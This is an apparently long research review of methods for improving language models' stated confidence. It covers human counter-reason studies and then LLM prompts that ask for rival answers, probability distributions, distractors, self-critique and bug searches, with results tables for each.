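Listing counter-reasons did not reduce overconfidence in the largest test outside the laboratory. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to state a minimum goal for a real case and estimate the probability of reaching it. They asked 212 of the lawyers to list reasons why they might fail before giving the probability. Average confidence was 64.3 percent both in this group and among the rest, but only about 57 percent of all the lawyers reached their goal. In both groups, lawyers who gave probabilities above 60 percent were clearly overconfident.

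The analysis included eighteen lawyers in the first group who refused to give any reason, but they are too few to explain the result. Most of the reasons lawyers gave were about the facts of the case, the judge and jury, or the witnesses. Only 3.2 percent concerned the skill or preparation of the lawyers or their opponents. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that lawyers start from the outcome they want and adjust too little, and that they overestimate their control over the result. In earlier experiments, thinking about the weaknesses of their case had helped people who argued simulated cases, where they had less at stake. Another possibility is that practising lawyers have already thought about the weaknesses of their cases, so listing them adds as little as giving a supporting reason did for the students in Oregon.

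Laboratory results have been mixed too. *Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) cites two later studies that had difficulty replicating the 1980 finding. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues describe another study in which arguments against the chosen answer did not affect calibration, and one in which imagining pessimistic scenarios, an exercise similar to a pre-mortem, did not reduce people's optimism about their own futures.

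Walters and colleagues compared two prompts. In one, people wrote two reasons for an answer they had rejected, and in the other, they wrote two pieces of missing information that would help them decide. The first experiment used four-option questions and gave each prompt to a separate group. In the second, people answered ten two-option questions without a prompt and then ten with one. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

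| Experiment and prompt | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, no prompt | 61.1 | 37.6 | 23.5 |
| Four options, reasons for another answer | 61.4 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Four options, missing information | 56.8 | 41.3 | 15.5 |
| Two options, reasons for the other answer | 68.0 → 66.0 | 63.5 → 62.6 | 4.5 → 3.4 |
| Two options, missing information | 67.8 → 62.8 | 62.3 → 62.0 | 5.5 → 0.8 |

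In the first experiment, listing reasons for another answer reduced overconfidence only because people got more answers right. It did not lower their confidence. In the second experiment, it lowered confidence by 2 points and had no significant effect on overconfidence. Listing missing information lowered confidence in both experiments, although in the second the two prompts did not differ significantly in how much they reduced overconfidence.

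Considering missing information also had a more selective effect. On topics where people were usually overconfident, such as the calories in food, it cut overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points. On topics where they were well calibrated or underconfident, such as the populations of US states, the change was only 1.3 points. The difference between the two groups of topics just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.063). This is the best sign in the human research that the effect is not just a uniform shift in confidence, but it is little evidence of whether the effect differs between right and wrong answers within a topic.

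Sieck and colleagues explain overconfidence differently, in a way that would account for some of the failures. They propose that people notice which option feels more familiar, build an explanation of why it is true, and hardly consider the other. On this account, listing pros and cons is an awkward remedy because people don't store their knowledge in that form. Sieck and colleagues instead had students assume each option in turn was true, explain why, and give the probability that it really was. The two probabilities didn't have to add up to 100 percent, so the researchers divided the one for the chosen answer by their sum. Someone who gave 80 percent to the chosen answer and 40 percent to the other would end up with 80/120, or about 67 percent. Explaining each option reduced overconfidence more than rating each one without an explanation, but on some questions it left people underconfident.

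Other psychologists doubt that there is a bias to correct, because tricky questions and random error in people's judgments could be enough to make them look overconfident. Walters and colleagues drew the questions for their second experiment at random from a large set and still found about 5 points of overconfidence, so tricky questions can't be the whole explanation, though random error might still be.

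### When people have to find too many reasons

Asking people for many reasons against an answer can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002), students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and learned who had won. Some then listed either 2 or 10 ways the war could have turned out differently, and all estimated how likely the actual outcome would have seemed beforehand. Their average estimate was 58 percent with no list, 54 percent after listing 2 ways and 68 percent after listing 10.

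Sanna and colleagues attribute this to how hard the task felt. People who struggle to think of ten alternative outcomes conclude that there can't be many, so the actual outcome seems more inevitable. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports that the backfire disappeared when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. *Integrating Temporal Biases* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2004) found the same pattern in students' confidence about an upcoming exam. Four weeks before it, those who listed 3 ways to do badly rated their chances at 6.9 on an 11-point scale, compared with 8.2 for those who listed nothing. A few minutes before the exam, students who listed 12 ways to do badly were more confident (8.0) than those who listed nothing (7.0).

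There is good reason not to rely on the hindsight and exam results alone, though they may still be sound. Lawrence Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012, after another psychologist had reported "odd statistical patterns" in his data, according to Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012). A later article on the same site, *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*, reported that eight of his papers had been retracted.

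This mechanism is known as the ease-of-retrieval effect, and other researchers disagree about how strong it is. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect, though publication bias might account for up to a third of it. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a critic's blog post, argues that publication bias could account for all of it. In *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021), three studies found no effect on witnesses' confidence, and an attempt to replicate the original finding with 661 people failed. This evidence makes it doubtful that a long list of counter-reasons backfires, even in people.

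### What to expect from models

If the 1980 results carry over to language models, asking a model for a counter-reason should lower its stated confidence, while asking for a supporting reason should change little. Asking for both may fail because the model may write a counter-reason that only qualifies the supporting one. A model that reasons step by step has often already argued for its answer, so the counter-reason may need to address something that reasoning left out. A model's counter-reasons are also worth checking, since some people wrote supporting reasons when asked for contradicting ones.

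If models respond as people did, listing counter-reasons should also improve calibration more readily than discrimination, and it could make an already well-calibrated model underconfident. If the model is free to change its answer, overconfidence may fall because accuracy rises, as happened in the study by Walters and colleagues, so a test should report accuracy and confidence separately. Researchers have since tried counter-reasons and alternative answers on models.

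Some of the human mechanisms have no obvious equivalent in a model. A model has no client and no case to win, so the lawyers' failure is weak evidence against the method. We also have no reason to assume that a model treats the tenth reason as harder to find than the second and draws a conclusion from that difficulty. One-sided attention to the chosen answer has a rough parallel, because everything a model writes after its answer depends partly on that answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models assign higher confidence to answers that appear in their own turn of the conversation.

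The most important difference between people and models here may be that models produce objections easily. People found it hard to contradict their own answers, and it may be hardest when the answer is right and they know the subject well. A fluent model can write a plausible objection to almost any answer. If its objections to right answers are as convincing as its objections to wrong ones, they don't help distinguish the two and can at most lower every confidence score.

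## Does making the model consider other answers improve its score?

A model can name competing answers and score each of them, instead of looking for flaws in one answer. If two answers can't both be right, the more confidence the model gives one, the less it can give the other. Writing down an objection doesn't limit the score in this way, because the model can still give its answer a score of 95.

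### Several guesses, each with a probability

Tian and colleagues based their version on the psychologists' work on considering the opposite. They prompt the model for its $k$ best guesses and the probability, from 0 to 1, that each is correct. The reply must list each guess followed by its probability, with no other words. The user then takes the guess with the highest probability as the answer and its probability as the score. The prompt doesn't require the probabilities to add up to 1.

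With GPT-3.5 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, ECE fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four. (The preprint of May 2023 had slightly different figures of 0.243, 0.140 and 0.070.)

ECE also fell on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, but the most confident answers became less reliable. In the preprint, accuracy among the more confident half of the answers fell from 0.538 to 0.395. The published version averages the accuracy of the most confident answers over all possible cut-offs, and this measure also fell, from 0.545 to 0.455. Someone who accepted only high-scoring answers would have received a larger share of wrong ones with the better-calibrated prompt. Both measures also fall when a model gets fewer answers right overall, so they are weaker evidence of bad ranking than a fall in AUROC would be.

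### How a shared total limits the top score

Suppose a model has to name the birthplace of a little-known composer and answers Linz. Asked about each city separately, it gives Linz 80, Graz 50 and Salzburg 30. These add up to 160, the same kind of excess that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in multiple-choice questions. The probabilities $p_i$ of answers that exclude each other can add up to at most 1, so the top one is limited to what the others leave over:

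$$p_1 \le 1 - \sum_{i \ge 2} p_i$$

Dividing every score by the sum satisfies this condition and gives Linz 50, Graz 31 and Salzburg 19, but it can also go wrong.

| Scores given separately | Sum | Top score after division | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linz 80, Graz 50, Salzburg 30 | 160 | 50 | None |
| Linz 80, Lima 2, Tokyo 0 | 82 | 98 | The rivals are implausible |
| Linz 20, Graz 15, Salzburg 5 | 40 | 50 | The right answer, Vienna, is missing |
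| Linz 80, "Linz, Austria" 80 | 160 | 50 | The answers are the same |

When Vienna is missing from the list, the model's low scores are appropriate, and forcing them to add up to 100 makes the model look far more confident than it was. If $k$ answers share the whole 100 percent, the top one always gets at least $100/k$. With two answers, the top score can't go below 50, even when neither is likely to be right.

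One fix is to add "none of the above" to the list, so the model can assign probability to answers it hasn't named. Another is to divide by the sum only when it is above 100. Linz then stays at 20 when Vienna is missing, and the 80 stays at 80 when the rivals are Lima and Tokyo. With this rule, implausible rivals do no harm, but they don't reduce overconfidence either.

When a question has more than one right answer, the scores need not add up to 100. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses a prompt that requests a separate confidence for each of the top $k$ answers and sets no total.

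Dividing each answer's score by the total for its question can also change the ranking of answers to different questions, which temperature scaling cannot do. Suppose the model gives 80 to a right answer whose rivals score 15 and 5, and 80 to a wrong answer whose rivals score 50 and 30. After division, the right answer stays at 80 and the wrong one falls to 50, so the right answer now ranks higher. This differential shift happens only if rivals tend to score higher on the questions the model gets wrong.

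### Asking for a full distribution

In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) asked the model to reason about the question, list all possible answers and give them probabilities that must add up to 1. On open-ended questions, the list includes "None of the above". They compared this method with asking for one score and with asking for two guesses, using three multiple-choice datasets and two open-ended ones, mostly on medicine.

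| Model and questions | ECE, one score | ECE, two guesses | ECE, distribution | AUROC, one score | AUROC, two guesses | AUROC, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 | 0.648 | 0.734 | 0.760 |
| GPT-4.1, open-ended | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 | 0.679 | 0.705 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-V3, multiple choice | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 | 0.689 | 0.707 | 0.733 |
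| DeepSeek-V3, open-ended | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 | 0.712 | 0.671 | 0.731 |
| Qwen3-30B, multiple choice | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.171 | 0.656 | 0.645 | 0.680 |
| Qwen3-30B, open-ended | 0.519 | 0.477 | 0.274 | 0.626 | 0.634 | 0.681 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 | 0.658 | 0.655 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-4B, open-ended | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 | 0.645 | 0.640 | 0.681 |

Asking for two guesses lowered ECE in all eight comparisons, but it raised AUROC in only four and lowered it in the other four. Asking for more than two brought no substantial further improvement. The distribution improved both measures in all eight, though the gain in AUROC ranged from 0.012 to 0.112. It changed accuracy by at most about 2 points, so the lower ECE came from lower scores rather than better answers. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, remained badly overconfident. With the distribution, its Brier score on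 open-ended questions was 0.333, whereas stating its overall accuracy of 32 percent every time would have given 0.219.

Wang and colleagues also removed the prompt's requirement that the scores add up to a set total, and instead divided the scores by their sum afterwards. For GPT-4.1, the division raised AUROC from 0.680 to 0.750 on multiple-choice questions but lowered it from 0.733 to 0.674 on open-ended ones. Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern. This is probably because a multiple-choice question lists every alternative, while on an open-ended question the sum depends on which answers the model happened to list. GPT-4.1's AUROC was higher on both kinds of question when the prompt required the total than when the scores were divided afterwards. Removing the "None of the above" option affected the small model most, raising Qwen3-4B's ECE on open-ended questions from 0.331 to 0.501.

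Asking for a distribution made results worse on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B solved 73.4 percent of them when it gave one score and 67.0 percent when it gave a distribution, while ECE rose from 0.239 to 0.305 and AUROC fell from 0.741 to 0.653. ECE rose by almost exactly as much as accuracy fell, so the model was probably about as confident as before while solving fewer problems. With two guesses, accuracy and ECE also got worse, but AUROC rose to 0.774. Wang and colleagues argue that a chain of mathematical steps leads to one result and leaves few plausible alternatives. Further training with a reward for calibrated scores removed the deficit, but someone who can only change the prompt can't do this.

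### Scoring the rivals separately

A model that sees all the candidate answers together can use simple arithmetic to make its probabilities add up to 1, whatever probability it would have given each answer alone. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, argue that this hides useful information. They suspect that a model that knows little about a subject tends to accept any claim it is shown. For example, it might give a 60 percent probability that an actor was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, a 60 percent probability that he was born in 1990.

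They tested the suspicion on 1,000 trivia questions with Qwen3-8B. For each question, they added up the model's confidence in ten candidate answers. The mean and median totals were higher for questions the model got wrong, which is the condition for a differential shift. But the totals for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, with many wrong answers near 0 and many right ones above 1.

Their method, DINCO, starts by having the model produce an answer and several *distractors*, meaning other answers that could be true instead. It then asks for confidence in each one in a separate prompt. With $c_0$ for the confidence in the main answer and $c_i$ for the confidence in distractor $i$, the adjusted score is

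$$\frac{c_0}{\max\left(1,\; c_0 + \sum_i u_i\, d_i\, c_i\right)}$$

The weight $u_i$ shrinks when a distractor repeats another one, and $d_i$ shrinks when the distractor doesn't contradict the main answer. Both weights come from a small separate model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, which handles cases like "Linz" and "Linz, Austria". Without the weights, ECE for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.171 to 0.358. The 1 in the denominator prevents the division from raising a score. Finally, DINCO averages the adjusted score with agreement among samples.

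The version that uses only the model's written replies is closest to a prompt. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models.

| Source of the score | GPT-4.1, ECE | GPT-4.1, AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten guesses in one reply | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Distractors scored separately, then division | 0.213 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.595 |
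| The same, averaged with agreement among five samples | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |

Separate scoring cut ECE sharply but hardly changed AUROC, which fell slightly for GPT-4.1 and rose slightly for Gemini. Agreement among samples was much better at finding errors in both models. For choosing which answers to escalate, ten plain samples were the better use of ten calls.

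The full method did much better with access to token probabilities, which it uses both to find distractors and to measure confidence. Its AUROC was 0.786 for GPT-4.1 and 0.762 for Gemini, with ECE below 0.09 for both. Comparing an answer with its alternatives therefore seems sound, but the confidence scores that models write may be too coarse to get the full benefit.

### Justifying each candidate first

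A model can list a rival answer in a few words without ever examining the case for it. In *Think Twice Before Assure*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the model argue for every candidate answer before it gives a score. Sieck and colleagues similarly had students assume each option was true and explain why.

The method, often called "Think Twice", has two steps. First, the model receives the question with one candidate presented as the answer, and writes an explanation to try to justify it. It does this separately for each candidate. Then the model receives a new prompt with the question and all the explanations, and gives several guesses with a probability for each, as in the prompt by Tian and colleagues. The order of the explanations affects the scores, so the researchers averaged the results over several shuffled orders.

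Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on six sets of questions with fixed options. Two ask whether a review is positive (IMDB and Flipkart), two ask whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and HANS), and two test common sense. Every method scored the same answers, so differences in accuracy can't explain the results. All figures are AUROC.

| Questions | Several guesses | Think Twice | Ordinary reasoning instead of justifications | Think Twice without shuffling | Several guesses, averaged over varied prompts |
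|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.828 | 0.879 | 0.724 | 0.759 | 0.877 |
| Flipkart | 0.793 | 0.813 | 0.766 | 0.717 | 0.764 |
| SNLI | 0.636 | 0.779 | 0.671 | 0.706 | 0.690 |
| HANS | 0.533 | 0.699 | 0.537 | 0.607 | 0.719 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.694 | 0.835 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.787 |
| PIQA | 0.768 | 0.834 | 0.813 | 0.804 | 0.879 |

Think Twice beat the plain request for several guesses on all six sets. On the review and inference questions, it lowered the scores of wrong answers markedly, and by more than those of right answers. In a control with ordinary reasoning, the model wrote the same number of explanations but could argue for any answer. AUROC was lower every time than with Think Twice, so extra text alone was not enough to produce the gain.

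But part of the gain came from averaging. Without shuffling, AUROC fell by between 0.03 and 0.12, and on both sets of reviews it ended up below that of the plain guesses. Averaging over varied prompts, with no justifications at all, beat Think Twice on HANS and PIQA. The advantage also nearly disappeared with GPT-4, a stronger model. Li and colleagues report GPT-4 results only on Flipkart, where AUROC was 0.810 with Think Twice and 0.808 with plain guesses. One dataset isn't enough to be sure, but this result gives little reason to expect large gains from the justifications in more capable models.

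### Scoring every label

When the possible answers form a short fixed list, the prompt can ask the model to score each one. *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues, 2025) does this for judgments about conversations, such as how helpful a reply is on a scale from 0 to 4. For each label, the model assesses whether the label is correct, looks for errors in that assessment, gives a final view and states a probability. The label with the highest probability becomes the answer.

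The labels have an order, and a correction called distance-aware calibration uses it. If $C_i$ is the probability for label $i$ and $E$ is the chosen label, the corrected score is

$$\frac{\sum_i C_i\, W_i}{\sum_i C_i}, \qquad W_i = \frac{1}{1 + |i - E|}$$

The original formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Suppose the model gives 90 to a rating of 3, 60 to a rating of 4, 50 to a rating of 2 and nothing to the rest. The neighbouring ratings, 2 and 4, each have a weight of one half, so the corrected score is (0.90 + 0.30 + 0.25) / 2.00, or about 73. If the 60 and the 50 had gone to ratings of 0 and 1 instead, the score would be about 61. Plain division by the sum gives 45 in both cases. The correction counts part of the confidence in nearby ratings towards the chosen one. This makes sense if a near miss is almost as good as an exact match, but it can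 leave the score too high if only an exact match counts.

In tests with two older models, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B, the full method had the best average results on a public set of rated conversations. The results were less clear on Amazon's private set of 314 conversations.

| Request | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the answer only, with reflection | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.687 |
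| Score for every label | 0.169 | 0.138 | 0.591 |
| Score for every label, with reflection | 0.301 | 0.256 | 0.697 |
| The same, with the distance correction | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.740 |

On its own, scoring every label gave an AUROC of only 0.591. Adding reflection improved the ranking but almost doubled ECE. The distance correction then restored most of the lost calibration and, because it uses the other labels' scores, improved the ranking further. A single score with reflection still had the best ECE and Brier score, but Bodhwani and colleagues attribute its low ECE to an unbalanced set of labels and to scores that cluster in a narrow range. The full method is better at finding doubtful ratings here, but its scores need recalibration before they are used as probabilities.

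### Results across methods

The benefit of considering rival answers seems to depend on the task. In the broadest comparison so far, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 24 methods, including several guesses, the full distribution, Think Twice and a simplified DINCO. They used two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, with 500 questions from each of four question sets. No method was best throughout, but methods that compare candidate answers generally did well. Their advantage was clearest on multiple-choice questions, where the list of rivals is complete. On open-ended questions, averaging stated confidence over several replies and combining different signals also worked well.

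For a task with fixed labels, asking for a probability distribution over all the labels is therefore a sensible first step. It takes one call and improved both calibration and ranking in tests by Wang and colleagues. On open-ended questions the method needs a "none of the above" option, and on mathematics it needs a check that accuracy hasn't dropped. The best models of 2026 may gain less because their ECE on ConfidenceBench was already low, so most of any improvement would have to come from better ranking.

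## Does asking the model why it could be wrong improve its score?

There are three common ways to ask a model to doubt its answer. A call for caution tells the model to avoid overconfidence or to give low scores, without pointing to anything in the answer. An open question, such as "could you be wrong?", lets the model decide what kind of objections to raise and how many. A directed search has the model look for specific faults, such as inputs that would make a piece of code fail, before it gives its score. A search might turn up new information about the answer. A call for caution adds none, so it can only help separate right answers from wrong ones if the model could already tell them apart but its score without the call didn't reflect this.

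### Telling the model to be careful

*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) added an instruction to the usual confidence request, telling the model to be very cautious and "assign low confidence to most of your answers". The paper's example is GPT-3.5 on an object-counting task. With the plain request, only about half of the answers given a confidence of 100 were right. With the cautious one, about 90 percent of the answers given 100 were right, as were about 10 percent of those given 10. The paper reports that AUROC rose by 29 percent and ECE fell by 16 percent.

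The ranking could improve because nearly all the plain scores were tied at 100. When GPT-3.5 had to give most of its answers low scores, the answers that kept high scores tended to be the correct ones. Recalibration can't separate answers with tied scores. The benefit should be smaller for models whose plain scores already vary.

The full SteerConf method asks each question five times, with instructions that range from very cautious to very confident. It multiplies the mean of the five scores, $\mu$, by two measures of consistency:

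$$c = \mu \cdot \kappa_{\text{ans}} \cdot \kappa_{\text{conf}}, \qquad \kappa_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}$$

Here $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$ is the share of replies that give the most common answer, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 and four of the five replies agree, the result is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85, or about 54.

For GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning, this method gave an average ECE of 0.117 and an AUROC of 0.754 over five sets of questions. Sampling one unchanged prompt five times and measuring agreement gave an ECE of 0.187 and an AUROC of 0.730. A single plain score had an AUROC of only 0.564, so most of the improvement in ranking came from repetition rather than the changes in wording. The wording mattered more with Llama 3, where AUROC was 0.745, compared with 0.652 for plain repetition. The method sometimes made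 calibration worse. Without step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3's ECE on business ethics rose from 0.150 to 0.265, possibly because the formula can only lower the average score and makes it too low when it is already about right.

Warning a model and challenging it can have different effects, as two older prompts show. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, had models label their answers certain or uncertain instead of giving a number. The "punish" prompt warned the model that it would be punished for calling a wrong answer certain. The "challenge" prompt disputed the answer after the model gave it. The table gives the percentages of right and of wrong answers that each model called uncertain, calculated from their results on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

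| Model | Plain: right / wrong | Punish: right / wrong | Challenge: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 5 / 22 | 45 / 77 | 97 / 98 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 9 / 26 | 11 / 32 | 73 / 84 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 14 / 38 | 24 / 51 | 96 / 84 |

The threat of punishment made all three models doubt more of their answers, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. The challenge made them doubt nearly everything. ChatGPT even doubted right answers more often than wrong ones, and the few answers it still called certain were right only 12 percent of the time, down from 46 percent with the plain prompt. (It may have replaced some wrong answers when challenged and been certain about the replacements.)

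Ni and colleagues also measured how often the label matched the answer's correctness, but a model that is usually wrong can score well on this measure by labeling every answer uncertain. On HotpotQA, a harder set of questions, the challenge raised LLaMA2's share of matching labels from 0.52 to 0.87. The model got only 12 percent of those questions right, so it would have scored 0.88 if it had labeled every answer uncertain.

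### "Could you be wrong?"

The psychologist Thomas Hills took the open question from research on human decisions. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, put it to ChatGPT-4o after three flawed answers:

- The model had matched words about family with the name Sara and words about work with John. When asked, it acknowledged that it had followed gender stereotypes.
- It had picked an answer to a medical question about a disease of a fictional organ, although one option was "I don't know". When asked, it pointed out that the disease appeared to be fictional.
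- It had described the "too much choice" effect, the idea that more options make people less likely to choose, without mentioning that a large meta-analysis found an average effect close to zero. When asked, it brought up failed replications and publication bias.

Hills ran each example more than ten times with similar results, and found comparable results with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The examples show that a model can omit relevant knowledge from its first answer and supply it after a short follow-up, which could help a reviewer.

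Hills's results don't show that the question improves confidence scores. Hills didn't ask for scores, measure accuracy, or try the question on answers without flaws. All three published replies begin by admitting that the model could be wrong. If the model also says this after right answers, the admission is useless for finding errors.

Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CritiCal*, did measure confidence. For self-critique, they prompt the model to reassess the question, look for ambiguities and gaps in its reasoning, and revise both its answer and its confidence. The table shows the results for two 7-billion-parameter models.

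| Model and questions | ECE, plain | ECE, self-critique | AUROC, plain | AUROC, self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, single facts | 0.195 | 0.238 | 0.628 | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5, several facts combined | 0.226 | 0.238 | 0.612 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5, mathematics | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.571 | 0.578 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, single facts | 0.326 | 0.327 | 0.598 | 0.602 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, several facts combined | 0.261 | 0.278 | 0.559 | 0.541 |
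| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, mathematics | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.274 | 0.271 |

ECE got worse in all six comparisons, though sometimes only slightly, and AUROC hardly changed. Zong and colleagues also repeated the critique for up to five rounds with four models. On average, both measures got worse on factual questions and improved slightly on mathematics. Over the rounds, Llama's confidence fell and Qwen's rose, so an open request to reconsider doesn't reliably lower confidence.

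Fine-tuning worked better. Zong and colleagues trained the models on critiques that GPT-4o wrote with access to the correct solutions. On questions that combine several facts, this reduced Qwen's ECE to 0.179 and raised its AUROC to 0.644. A critique can evidently help when its author knows where the reasoning went wrong, but a model criticizing its own answer usually doesn't know that.

### Searching for bugs

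The most detailed test of a directed search is *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic programming problems that typically require changes to several files. The models worked as agents, able to read files and run commands over many steps. A second agent, built on the same model, was then given the task and the finished patch, and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. It could read and search the code but not run it.

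The plain prompt told the reviewer to review the patch and give a probability. The bug-finding prompt told it that its job was to find problems, such as edge cases, failure modes and gaps, and report them before giving the probability. Both versions presented the patch as material to judge, so models' extra confidence in answers that appear in their own turn doesn't distort the comparison.

The table shows the study's results, except for the last column, which gives the Brier score a model would get by stating its overall success rate as its confidence in every answer.

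| Model | Patches that passed | Mean score, plain → bug search | ECE, plain → bug search | Brier score, plain → bug search | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73 → 61 | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 → 62 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61 → 47 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.26 | 0.20 |

The bug search improved ECE and the Brier score for every model. Across the three models, the share of failing patches that scored 70 or more fell from 72 to 45 percent. But the scores were still far too high, and all three models did worse than the constant.

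One task shows how looking for bugs can help. The patch was supposed to make the OpenLibrary website return an identifier for books from Project Runeberg, and it added the identifier to a list of fields that the site's search fetches. The plain reviewer gave it 85 because the change matched the way the site handles other identifiers. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25 because it found that a later function leaves the field out of the response. The patch failed. This counter-reason points to a particular place in the code, so a person could check it in a minute or two.

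### Uniform or differential?

Most of the patches failed, so any prompt that lowers every score will improve ECE. Kaddour and colleagues therefore calculated how far each patch's score dropped, from $s$ with the plain prompt to $b$ with the bug search, and compared the average drop for failing and passing patches:

$$\Delta = \overline{(s - b)}_{\text{fail}} - \overline{(s - b)}_{\text{pass}}$$

$\Delta$ is close to zero for a uniform shift and positive for a differential one.

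| Model | Drop, passing patches | Drop, failing patches | $\Delta$ | p-value | AUROC, plain → bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 13 | 0.18 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 8 | 0.09 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

The bug search shifted GPT's scores uniformly. Platt scaling of the plain scores reduced calibration error much more, bringing ECE down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 after the bug search. The rescaled scores still have an AUROC of only 0.58, so they must lie close to the 35 percent success rate and are little help in identifying bad patches, but the bug search was no better at identifying them.

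Gemini and Claude lowered the scores of failing patches more than those of passing patches, which recalibration can't do. But the evidence for this is weak because only 22 of Gemini's patches and 27 of Claude's passed. Claude's AUROC of 0.64 has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.51 to 0.76, which overlaps heavily with the interval for the plain review (0.42 to 0.67). If the true effects are as large as the observed ones, a study would need about 270 tasks for an 80 percent chance of detecting Claude's effect and about 440 for Gemini's.

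The extra work could also explain some of the improvement. The bug-finding reviewer took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 per patch, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for the plain one. A plain reviewer told to look at more of the code might have done as well, and so might the average of two plain reviews, which would cost about $0.46. The study includes neither comparison. For GPT, the additional $0.29 per patch only lowered the scores, which recalibration can do at almost no cost once some outcomes are known.

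Kaddour and colleagues also had agents estimate the chance of success before anyone had attempted the task. These estimates had an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. For Claude, the bug search predicted failure no better than the estimate made before there was a patch. They suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is, and that looking for bugs counteracts this. On one task, an agent put the chance of success at 45% before the attempt because the solution needed a technical detail that would be hard to guess. After seeing a tidy patch, the plain reviewer put it at 82%, but the patch failed.

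GPT and Claude had their best ECE, 0.19 and 0.21, when agents judged an attempt that was three quarters complete. Both figures were lower than after either kind of review, including the bug search, but AUROC was only 0.53 and 0.52. GPT's average score at that point was 47 and Claude's was 17, which was 10 points below Claude's success rate. Between the first checkpoint and the last, Claude's average score fell slightly more for attempts that succeeded (46 points) than for those that failed (38 points), so a tool that stopped work whenever confidence fell would have been as likely to discard a good patch as a bad one.

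### Pre-mortems in forecasting

Forecasting is a harder test of counter-reasons, because the model can't inspect a future event as it can a patch. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using 100 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2024 and four models from that year: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two versions of Claude 3.5. The table shows the prompts closest to counter-reasons, along with one that did badly. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

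| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.4 points |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 | 15.2 points |
| Pre-mortem | −0.008 | 15.4 points |
| Review the response for errors | −0.004 | 16.5 points |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 points |
| Write five candidate answers and select one | +0.033 | 17.5 points |

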